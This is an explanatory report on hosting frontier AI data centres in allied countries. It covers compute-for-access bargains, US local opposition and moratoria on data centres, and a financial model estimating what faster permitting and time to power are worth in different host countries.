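# Locating AI data centres in allied countries: backstops, permits, access deals and bargaining power

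## What does it mean to host frontier AI computing in an allied country?

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run on very large numbers of specialised chips. Companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, need data centres to house those chips, most of which are in the United States. Power, permits and local consent have become harder to get there, so companies are also looking abroad, and some governments friendly to the United States want to host the data centres. A country that accepts such a project is called the host state. The data centre uses the host state's land and electricity and is subject to its law, whoever owns the machines inside.

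### What a data centre contains and does

Chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Racks of servers hold the chips, and a fast network lets thousands of them work on one job. The site also has liquid cooling, heavy electrical equipment and often generators. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost. Suppliers charge much the same for this equipment everywhere, so cheap land or labour gives a country only a small advantage. Chips and servers also date quickly. Operators replace them every three to six years, so a host country that wants to stay in the business needs a new supply each time.

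The industry measures the size of a site by its electric power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware, and needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 households. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a nuclear power station, and companies now plan single sites of several gigawatts.

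The chips are used to train models and to run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. In training, a great many chips must exchange results constantly, so developers gather as many as they can in one place. In 2025, Anthropic expected that frontier training would need sites of 5 GW by 2028. An inference request is a small, separate job that any cluster with a copy of the model can handle on its own, so a developer can divide inference among many sites, including sites in different countries.

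This division already has commercial consequences. NDTV Profit, citing a CNBC report, said that Anthropic had held talks about sites of only 20 to 30 MW in the UK and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI had made similar enquiries in the Nordics. Small sites come into use sooner. The same article cited estimates from the property firm JLL that inference made up 9 per cent of data centre workloads in 2025 and training 14 per cent. By 2030, JLL expects inference to take 37 per cent of capacity and training 13 per cent, so the growth it expects is in the work that is easier to locate abroad.

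For most allies, hosting frontier computing would mean hosting inference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a 100 MW site as their standard example, which they describe as too small for frontier training. Inference is still sensitive because the developer has to load the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto machines in the host country, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model.

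### Where the world's compute is now

In the AI industry, "compute" means AI chips and machines, or the capacity they provide. The United States is usually said to have about 75 per cent of it, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) quotes these figures, as do many later papers. The American and Chinese shares come from a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of the large clusters known in May 2025.

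Epoch has since published an estimate that uses a different method, working out from customs records where chips ended up. The estimate, published in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The older figure of 75 per cent covers the large clusters known at one date, while the newer one covers chips supplied over several years, so the difference does not mean that the American share has fallen. The yearly shares, reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, show that compute is becoming more concentrated in the United States despite the projects announced abroad. The American share was between 60 and 63 per cent in 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half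 of 2026.

Countries' shares of AI compute depend on whether it is counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. Most allies own and host very little AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

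### Where the proposal comes from

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on AI policy, has done most to shape the idea as it now stands, though he began as a sceptic. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), he argued that most governments buying AI chips had no clear use for them. They were buying too few to train a frontier model or influence the world market, and they had no assured customers. He estimated that the EU's planned public "gigafactories" and France's larger projects would together make up perhaps 2 per cent of global compute in early 2027. He compared this with a major oil power's share of world oil production, which he put at around 5 per cent.

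By February 2026 Leicht's advice had become more positive. *Import Imperatives* urged middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) to secure frontier AI through "layered, diverse import deals". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he described a possible deal that he called compute-for-access. The host country would get data centres built for American developers, who are short of inference capacity. The developers would guarantee the host access to their frontier models at least on a par with the American commercial market.

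That answers one of Leicht's objections from 2025, since the developer is now the customer that was missing. It doesn't address the earlier essay's objection that energy prices and regulation prevent the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea from bringing chips online cheaply and at scale. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a host should be able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years, and diplomatic goodwill will not substitute for that capacity.

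Phillips-Robins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 by a different method. In their financial model, the time from a project's approval to running chips ("time to power") matters more than electricity prices or taxes. They also argued on geopolitical grounds that the United States lacks the electricity and political support to build everything at home, and would do better to spread construction among democracies than to rely on the Gulf.

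The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (August 2026) surveys the whole debate without taking a side. It sets the claimed benefits of hosting against six unresolved questions, including whether hosting would give Europe any leverage while chip design and models remain under foreign control. The most ambitious plans it found would have Europe host 15 per cent of the world's AI compute within a few years, or more than 50 GW.

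Some who share this worry reject the remedy. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the middle powers should instead pool their money and researchers to train their own frontier model, because a supplier can always restrict imported AI. Leicht accepts that only a model of their own would give certainty, but he roughly estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years and doubts that any government would pay its share.

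### The exchange

Reduced to its parts, the bargain looks like this.

| The host can offer | The host can ask for |
|---|---|
| Land, and power to go with it | Money: tax revenue, fees, payment for grid upgrades |
| Faster permits and grid connections | Capacity: a guaranteed share of the machines for its own users |
| A fiscal backstop | Model access: frontier models on the same terms as American users |

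A host can put any offer in the table against any request, not just the one in the same row. A fiscal backstop is a government's promise to cover part of the loss if the project or its tenant fails to pay. It costs the government nothing at signing but could cost a great deal later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tell governments to compete on speed rather than spend public money on an industry this profitable. The Future Society leaves open whether speed alone would attract enough investment or whether hosts would also have to offer subsidies and looser environmental rules.

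Model access is a new part of the bargain, unlike money. Leicht said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that no deal framework existing at the time included it.

### The parties and what they want

A real project involves more parties than the table suggests. The frontier developer wants working chips soon. According to Leicht, it may also want some of them outside the United States, because a company that runs all its inference in one country is exposed to that country's politics, including the public turning against data centres.

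Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run models on. Google, which holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, is the main exception. The others rent from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale, which are young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Cloud companies want long contracts that keep their machines busy. They may need sites abroad anyway, because many countries' privacy and data laws require some work to stay within their borders.

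The cloud company depends on a chip supplier and a lender. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of global AI compute. Nvidia wants buyers with enough electricity to run its chips, and export rules that let it sell to them. It already has plenty of demand. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the whole expansion, and infers that Washington has more leverage over where the chips go. The lender wants its money back even if the tenant fails or the project runs late. A neocloud with a short history and one large customer is a risky borrower, so a government guarantee becomes valuable.

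Host governments want revenue and investment, and the more ambitious ones also want security of supply. Unlike oil or gas, inference cannot be stored, as Leicht observed in 2025, so an interruption does harm immediately. The Future Society's survey opens with the example of an American export-control directive, since lifted, that ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models.

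The US government has pulled in two directions. Its "Pax Silica" initiative is meant to bind partner countries into an American-led AI supply chain. Yet on 20 November 2026 President Trump told a press conference that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, and that any that did would face a "tremendous tax". Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as adding that he had not yet told his own officials. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, also reported the threat, which is not yet policy. Ten days later Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem*, argued the opposite, that partnerships abroad are the way out of America's difficulties at home.

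### Three forms of ownership

In the most common arrangement, an American company owns the data centre and the host country supplies the location. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Microsoft in Kenya and OpenAI's cloud partners in the UK, and acknowledge that this is still largely foreign-run infrastructure. The host has no automatic control over the models, and if the provider stops sending updates, the version on local machines soon falls behind. The host does gain a company with capital sunk in its territory, which it can tax, inspect and require to work with local partners.

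A host can instead own the machines and rent them to Americans. The United Arab Emirates comes nearest to doing this. Under the arrangement Washington announced in May 2025, G42, an Emirati AI company, was to buy and run a large number of Nvidia chips itself. A host that owns the chips collects the rent and chooses the customers, within any limits the American export licence sets. It also loses money if the chips sit idle.

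Joint ownership divides both control and risk. France and the UAE are pursuing such a venture, worth more than $30 billion and backed by the Emirati investment fund MGX. An American company and a host country could do the same.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where AI firms have their headquarters with where they operate, and concluded that neither connection by itself gives a government control. For instance, Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. According to The Future Society, how much the form of hosting matters depends on the government's purpose. A government that wants to protect defence data probably needs a high degree of control over the machines, whereas foreign-owned machines on its territory might be enough to give it bargaining power.

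### What counts as an ally

"Allied" is used loosely in this debate. The term mainly covers countries that have a defence treaty with the United States, such as Japan and, through NATO, the UK and Norway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add India, which has no such treaty but is a democracy with a fast-growing power supply. The UAE is a partner, meaning that it works closely with Washington but has no mutual defence treaty with it.

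The UAE can build data centres quickly because its officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues weigh this advantage against the Gulf states' ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the security risks of their location. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

A host's standing in Washington also affects what it can ask for. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UAE had to work hard just to get American officials to approve the chips and could not demand more, while the early plans for an OpenAI site in Norway included the beginnings of an access arrangement. But even treaty allies can face restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that, to stop advanced AI chips reaching China, an American rule of 16 November 2026 requires a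 licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which is a treaty ally. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, so an American-owned data centre in Thailand can get its chips more easily than a Thai-owned one.

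## Would building abroad ease the political backlash?

One argument for building in allied countries is that many Americans no longer want data centres near them. The opposition is large and bipartisan, but so far it has moved projects around the United States more than it has reduced the total. A foreign site gives a developer some protection if opposition starts to limit how much gets built in the United States, but it would do little to calm the American towns that object.

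### The size of the opposition

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). Its first-quarter count was higher, at 75 or more projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026).

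Most of the projects in these counts have been delayed rather than cancelled. Fortune (2026) reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Miquel Vila, who compiles the figures, uses only public documents such as news reports, legal filings and social media. In WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), Vila acknowledges that a construction boom and heavier press coverage may push the numbers up. 10a Labs offers risk analysis to AI companies, though Vila says no client pays for the count.

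On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt large data centres, with a one-year order covering sites of 50 MW or more (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The order hurts the industry less than the headlines suggested because New York is still a small market. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, put the state's operating capacity at 205 MW, against 17,378 MW in Virginia, although developers had plans for almost 9,800 MW more in New York. Maine's legislature passed a similar freeze in April, but the governor vetoed it. By August, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states, and bans or restrictions in more than 100 local jurisdictions.

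Texas matters far more, because developers plan to build more there than in any other state Getlen compares. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited them. In September he also halted their environmental permits, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Texas resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. The audit is due on 10 December. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a moratorium when she takes office, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). In Virginia, the board of Loudoun County also voted in September to pause new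 data centre applications.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They favoured limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) called the industry's one victory. Many of the measures are milder than a ban. The most common kind caps a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW. Others impose a temporary pause, such as 180 days, or only advise the council. In many cases, state law protects projects that already have their approvals.

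The industry is still growing quickly. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an estimate that American capacity under construction rose 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *Data Center Report*, found that construction spending reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Industrial Info Resources lists 2,441 American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. Projects that opponents disrupted in the first half of 2026 were worth about 8 per cent of that sum. This comparison is rough because the two organisations count differently, and it predates the November votes.

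### What residents object to

Electricity bills come up most often. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that residential electricity prices have risen more than 10 per cent nationally since 2024 and more than 20 per cent in Ohio. Fuel costs and ageing equipment account for part of the rise. Data centres can add to it because a utility has to build lines and power stations for them and may spread the cost over all its customers. Getlen reports that the Virginia legislature's auditors expect power demand, if unrestrained, to double within ten years, mainly because of data centres, and system costs to rise with it.

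Residents also object to the water used for cooling, the noise, and the loss of farmland. They often have no way to check how much energy and water a particular site will use. Texas asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish those figures. By 3 December, six had indicated they were willing, KEDT reported.

The complaint about jobs is that a finished data centre employs few people, even though the town may have given up tax revenue to attract it. Virginia's auditors credit the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of state output a year, but those totals cover the whole state, and a town with one completed building may see little of either. Elias Wachtel argues in an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Gizmodo (2026), that most complaints about data centres exaggerate the drawbacks and overlook real benefits.

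Building data centres abroad would not address the fear that AI will automate people's work, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues list among the causes of the backlash. A model running in Finland can replace an office worker in Columbus just as well as one running in the United States.

### The argument for going abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the political case for allied sites briefly. Spelled out, it has four steps:

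1. Opposition blocks or slows enough American sites to matter to developers.
2. A site in an allied country does work that would otherwise have needed another American site.
3. Americans see that other countries share the burden, and politicians can more easily persuade them to accept their part of it.
4. A developer with sites under several governments loses less if one of them turns hostile.

A developer refused by one town can usually try another, although opposition is still expensive for the project it hits because delay costs a data centre more than almost anything else. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro told Reuters, in the report CNA carried, that developers were likely to move projects elsewhere rather than abandon them. The data-centre operator Digital Realty predicted that New York's moratorium would have the same effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this "jurisdictional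 arbitrage" and warn that it is under threat, since legislators have proposed restrictions even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma. A long moratorium in Texas would be stronger evidence for their argument than all 40 local votes, because many of the displaced projects would go there.

Whether a foreign site replaces an American one depends on whether the company is short of chips or of sites with power. If the world is short of chips, as the Center for a New American Security argues, a company that installs chips in Norway has fewer to install in Ohio, so it builds a little less at home. If the company has chips but lacks sites with power, the Norwegian site adds capacity and every American project goes ahead as before.

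Even full replacement would make only a small difference. In September the Texas grid operator placed 204 projects from its queue, with a combined demand of 66.4 GW, in its top tier, according to National Law Review. Leicht thinks a host should be able to offer one gigawatt, which is 1.5 per cent of that top-tier demand in Texas alone. The developer would also choose which American project to drop, and it might well choose the one with the worst grid connection rather than the one facing the most local opposition.

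Inference is the work most likely to move abroad, which further limits the effect. The smallest site that Anthropic discussed in the UK and the Nordic countries, at 20 MW, would fit under the 25 MW caps that many Midwestern towns put to a vote. A developer willing to build at that size doesn't need to leave the country to avoid the caps.

The step about sharing the burden is the hardest to believe. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) describes the campaign in Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus and residents worried about electricity, water, noise and the town's rural character. A data centre in Finland changes none of those things in Sunbury. A president or senator might find it useful to argue that allies are doing their share, but many of the decisions are made by county boards, town councils and local voters, who are deciding about their own area.

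A developer can still protect itself by spreading its sites across countries, even if opposition in Ohio does not ease. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this is practical for AI companies only where a large data centre takes about 18 to 24 months to build.

Building abroad also hedges against a different political risk, the federal government itself. Leicht wrote *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* when he thought Washington was trying to derail one of its leading technology companies, and he asked whether other democracies could offer developers better conditions. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm makes a similar case for Europe, citing the American government's treatment of Anthropic's property. Both arguments would hold even if no American town opposed data centres.

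### Whether opposition follows the data centres

Building abroad is less valuable as insurance if the host country turns against data centres for the same reasons as the United States, and there are signs that it might. Il Foglio's *From America to Asia, AI data centres are beginning to influence elections* (2026) compares data centres to nuclear power stations, which everyone thinks are necessary but nobody wants nearby. It says data centres became a political taboo in two years, whereas nuclear power took decades.

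In parts of Europe the conflict is older than the AI boom. Apple announced a data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in 2015. Objectors challenged its planning permission and lost in the High Court in October 2017, but Apple gave up the project in May 2018 while a further appeal was pending. By 2023 data centres were using 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity, according to its Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator had stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another, citing the lack of grid capacity. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand.

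The Dutch town of Zeewolde had a dispute over data centres similar to Ohio's. Its council backed a very large Meta data centre in December 2021. Two months later the national government froze new permits for the biggest data centres, and in March 2022 a local party that opposed the project came first in the municipal election. Meta dropped the site that summer.

A central government can overrule local opposition, as British ministers have shown. In May 2025 the housing secretary approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, north of London, that the district council had refused. That power makes England more attractive to developers, at least while ministers are willing to use it.

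People in poorer countries have also opposed data centres. The New Republic reports that in 2024 Indigenous leaders in Chile likened a Google facility to plunder. It describes a similar dispute in Brazil over building without the consent of the people whose land is affected.

These cases show that opposition can follow data centres abroad, though not that it always will. Most of them concern sites much smaller than the gigawatt campuses now under discussion, which may provoke a stronger reaction. The Future Society lists public backlash among the obstacles that could cap a European buildout. Power Shift Chronicles, a blog, argues that companies are hedging in the few places where a government will accept the political damage in exchange for access to AI. On that view, moving a data centre abroad shifts the backlash to the host government rather than ending it.

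Leicht is less worried. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that citizens of host countries would be unhappy, he answered that a data centre isn't all that bad for most of them, especially if Amazon has paid for it, and that a host could make narrow exceptions to its rules and keep the rest. He may be right, but voters in Sunbury chose limits even though Amazon was offering to pay there too.

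A host country's treatment of its own residents may matter more than its popularity in Washington. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Australia has promised regulatory priority to AI data centres that fund renewable energy and share benefits with local communities. The UK plans to offer discounted electricity in its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. If other British customers end up paying for that discount, it will create the same grievance that did the most damage in the United States.

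### The complaint that America is giving its assets away

A company that builds abroad to escape American politics may be accused of exporting investment, jobs and a strategic technology. President Trump is the most powerful person to make this objection. He wants to keep the industry at home, so in November he threatened to tax companies that build elsewhere. Uko quotes him as saying that communities which resist data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". A developer that goes abroad to avoid opposition from a county board in Ohio could therefore face opposition from the White House.

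For security researchers, the objection is dependence on host states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, warns that these states could gain lasting leverage over American decisions, and draws an imperfect analogy with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips. It does not conclude that hosting abroad is unacceptable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a similar warning, but only about the Gulf. They argue that the United States, having spent heavily to bring chipmaking home, should not move the next critical technology to another danger zone.

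The economic complaint about building abroad is in tension with the local complaint about data centres at home. If a finished data centre employs few people, as its neighbours say, then America loses few permanent jobs when one is built in Norway instead. America would still lose the construction work and the tax revenue, though a town that has waived the taxes would lose less revenue.

### Remedies at home

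Making developers cover the costs they create has support from both parties because it addresses the fear of higher electricity bills. Texas has drafted a standard contract under which a large customer would pay the full cost of the equipment connecting it to the grid, plus a minimum bill that depends on the peak demand it had reserved. Clark reported that in September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to encourage state regulators to protect other customers. The bill then stalled in the Senate, where the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it a fraud. Both candidates for Ohio's Senate seat had campaigned on the issue, so the dispute was partly over who would get the credit.

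Charging developers also clears out speculative projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues heard from people in the industry that two-thirds of data centre power requests are dropped when developers have to pay. But a very large new buyer can still raise bills by pushing up the market price of electricity, even after paying for its own cables.

A developer can go further and generate its own power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can open a data centre a year or more sooner, and Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that projects with their own power are exempt from the Texas grid pause. But it replaces complaints about electricity bills with complaints about air pollution. Jessica Baker of the campaign group Conserve Ohio told Reuters that many residents object even when the developer supplies its own electricity, because they worry about their children's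 health, especially about asthma. Turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

Building on federal land is one way around local refusal. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres, and developers plan a large campus on federal land in Ohio. Town councils usually have little say over such land. People who live next to it still share its grid and water supply and hear its noise, so they lose their power to object even though most of their reasons for objecting remain. Something similar can happen on private land. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later.

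Flexible demand gets less attention than any of these, and might achieve more. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. The International Energy Agency, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, estimates that if data centres could cut their demand just 1 per cent of the time, existing grids in the United States and the EU could take on about 110 GW of new data centres. They could do this with batteries, or by moving work to another hour or region. The grid would then need fewer new power lines, so there would be less cost to pass on to households and fewer lines across farmland.

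## How much is faster permitting worth?

A developer facing a long wait for power at home may pay for a shorter one abroad. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues published a financial model that gives the most detailed public estimate of what a shorter wait is worth. They estimate that a year's delay to a 100 MW data centre in the United States costs about $550 million, more than paying double for electricity would. But faster permits don't always save the developer a year, because the chips also need a grid connection, transformers and a finished building.

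### How the model works

The model places the same hypothetical data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the United States. It estimates the site's life-cycle value in each country, meaning the present value of its lifetime earnings after costs.

The costs include chips and servers, construction, electrical and cooling equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and each country's taxes. The site runs Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an hour on a GB200 sells for $10 at first and for less as newer chips appear, and that customers use the chips 70 per cent of the time. A site at full capacity would initially take in nearly $200 million a month.

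They then discount each year's cash flow at 6 per cent after inflation, their estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital. They assume the site operates for twelve years, then add a closing value of eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They model each country twice, once with the developer waiting for the grid and once with gas generators on site until the grid connection arrives, and average the results.

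Several of these assumptions are generous or simple: the owner pays from its own profits without borrowing, revenue is the same in every country, and every site takes a year to go from first operation to full capacity. Much of the real data is private, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask readers to trust the trends more than any single figure.

### What a delay costs

For a US site with a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, the model gives these losses:

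| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate (extra cooling) | $60 million |

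"Moderate" tariffs here are 20 per cent on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 per cent of the cost. Electricity matters less than many people expect because it costs less than 5 per cent of the American site's revenue in the main scenario.

The cost of a delay comes almost entirely from the discount rate. If every payment and receipt moves back by a year, the project is worth its old value divided by 1.06. For a $10 billion site, that is a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's figure. A company with a higher cost of capital, say 10 per cent, would lose a larger share, about 9 per cent of the value.

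In the model, a delay postpones revenue rather than destroying it, because the developer also buys its chips later. A developer that already has its chips but no power to run them could forgo up to $200 million of sales a month while the chips go out of date, compared with about $45 million a month if the chip purchase is delayed too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect idle chips to become a greater risk as developers commit to fixed delivery dates. They also argue that a frontier developer with late chips falls behind its rivals, a loss that discounting doesn't capture.

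The figures for shorter delays are less reliable. A six-month delay appears to cost 65 per cent as much as a full year because the model works in whole years. When a delay pushes the chip purchase into the next year, the site's modelled cost drops abruptly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge this and say it doesn't change the overall result.

Saving time is not always worth more than a tax break, either. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data centre operators, which is not in the model because the rules were still unclear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's head start is worth. But the Indian treasury would give up that revenue, whereas a faster permit costs a government little money.

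### Time to power by country

The estimates below cover the time from project approval to the first running chips and don't account for war in the Gulf. The last column gives the reported wait for a grid connection alone, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues took from the International Energy Agency and local reports.

| Country | Time to power | Grid queue alone |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months | Not listed |
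| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| UK | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | Not listed |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |

The British and German queues are longer than the times to power because half of each estimate is based on the developer starting on its own gas generators. A developer that can't get generators, or permission to run them, should expect to wait longer than the time shown in the middle column.

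On life-cycle value the UAE comes first, 3.5 per cent above the United States. Finland and Canada follow, then India in fifth place, and Germany is last. A change of about a year is enough to reorder the top of the list:

- If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth.
- If they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE.
- If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second.

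The ranking of countries is less reliable than the estimated cost of delay. The results imply that the five leading countries are within about 9 per cent of one another, so an error of several months in one country's timetable could change the order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their estimate for the United States and moderate to low confidence in the others.

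The American figure draws on 20 large projects tracked by Epoch AI. Those with their own power took an average of 13 months, and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have since lengthened. The estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by one company, Colt, and the UAE's figure relies heavily on a forecast for one unfinished campus.

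The assumption of equal revenue could matter even more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Google and Amazon charged for an older generation of chips in January 2026. Prices in most of the countries were within 10 per cent of each other, but South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to life-cycle value, so a lasting 23 per cent premium would more than make up for South Korea's slow timetable. The premium would help a cloud company that sells to Korean customers, but not an American developer using the site to serve its own users around the world.

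The country timelines leave out early permitting, which is their most important gap for a government thinking about permits. They start when a project has its main permits and a plan for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the earlier stages are mostly private and hard to compare, and that specialist firms often handle them and sell the finished site to a technology company. The omitted time can be long. Colt opened a data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while the model's appendix puts Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai at about three and a half years. The 18-month gap between Germany and the United States therefore doesn't show how much time German planning law adds.

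### What a faster host could ask for

Suppose a developer could build the same 100 MW site in either of two allied countries and expects the same return from both. One government then finds a way for the site to open twelve months sooner. Based on the American figure, this is worth about $543 million to the developer. The faster host can ask for anything up to that amount, but if it asks for more, the developer will go to the other country.

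Spread over twelve years at the model's 6 per cent, that sum is about $65 million a year, roughly what the site would pay for all its electricity at the American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The host could instead take its share as computing time. Under the model's link between revenue and value, giving the host free use of about 3 per cent of the machines would cost the developer as much as it gained from the extra year. Most costs grow with the size of the site, so for a 1 GW campus the sum would be about $5.4 billion, but the share of machines would still be about 3 per cent.

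A real host can charge only for its advantage over the best other site the developer can actually get. When India cuts a year from its timetable in the model, it creates more than $500 million of value and overtakes the United States but not the UAE. If the developer could build in the UAE, India could charge nothing. If the UAE were unavailable, India could charge for its lead over the United States, which must be less than the UAE's lead of about $350 million. If a moratorium also ruled out the American site, the next best would be Finland or Canada, and India could charge more.

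Britain is at a greater disadvantage because its industrial electricity costs about three times as much as America's. In the model, tripling the electricity price would cost an American site about $880 million, and opening a year sooner would offset only about 60 per cent of that.

The advantage also disappears if others match it. When every host cuts a year, the developer keeps the whole gain.

### Which delays a government can shorten

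Of all the delays to a project, the wait for planning consent is the one a government controls most directly, because it writes the rules and often employs the people who apply them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say projects in Finland are fairly quick partly because developers can seek several permits at once. In Texas, the operator of OpenAI's Abilene site applied on 11 January 2025 for a permit to run ten gas turbines and received it on 22 January. Germany planned and built its first terminal for liquefied natural gas in ten months, and Grimm argues from this example that data centres could be built faster too.

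A government has less control over the grid. It can reorder the queue quickly, or remove projects unlikely to be built. It can also let customers connect before the network is fully reinforced, on condition that they cut back at busy times. Texas does this for power stations and connects them in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. But once the spare capacity runs out, somebody has to build new lines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that one major line in South Korea is eight years behind schedule.

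Equipment comes from a world market that most host countries barely influence. Large transformers take on average more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. A government can remove its own tariffs or support new factories, but a new factory won't help a project that needs a transformer next year.

Construction itself typically takes 12 to 18 months (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Even in the United States, skilled labour is one of the shortages threatening large projects (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). A host can train workers or admit foreign engineers.

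These stages overlap, and the site opens when the slowest one ends. Faster building permits would not have opened Oracle's 1.3 GW campus in Wisconsin any sooner, because the power line was holding it up. The campus had its building permits, and two buildings were enclosed by September 2026. That month the state regulator closed its review of the line without a decision, and the line company had to apply again. TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* puts partial service as late as June 2028 and full power at April 2029.

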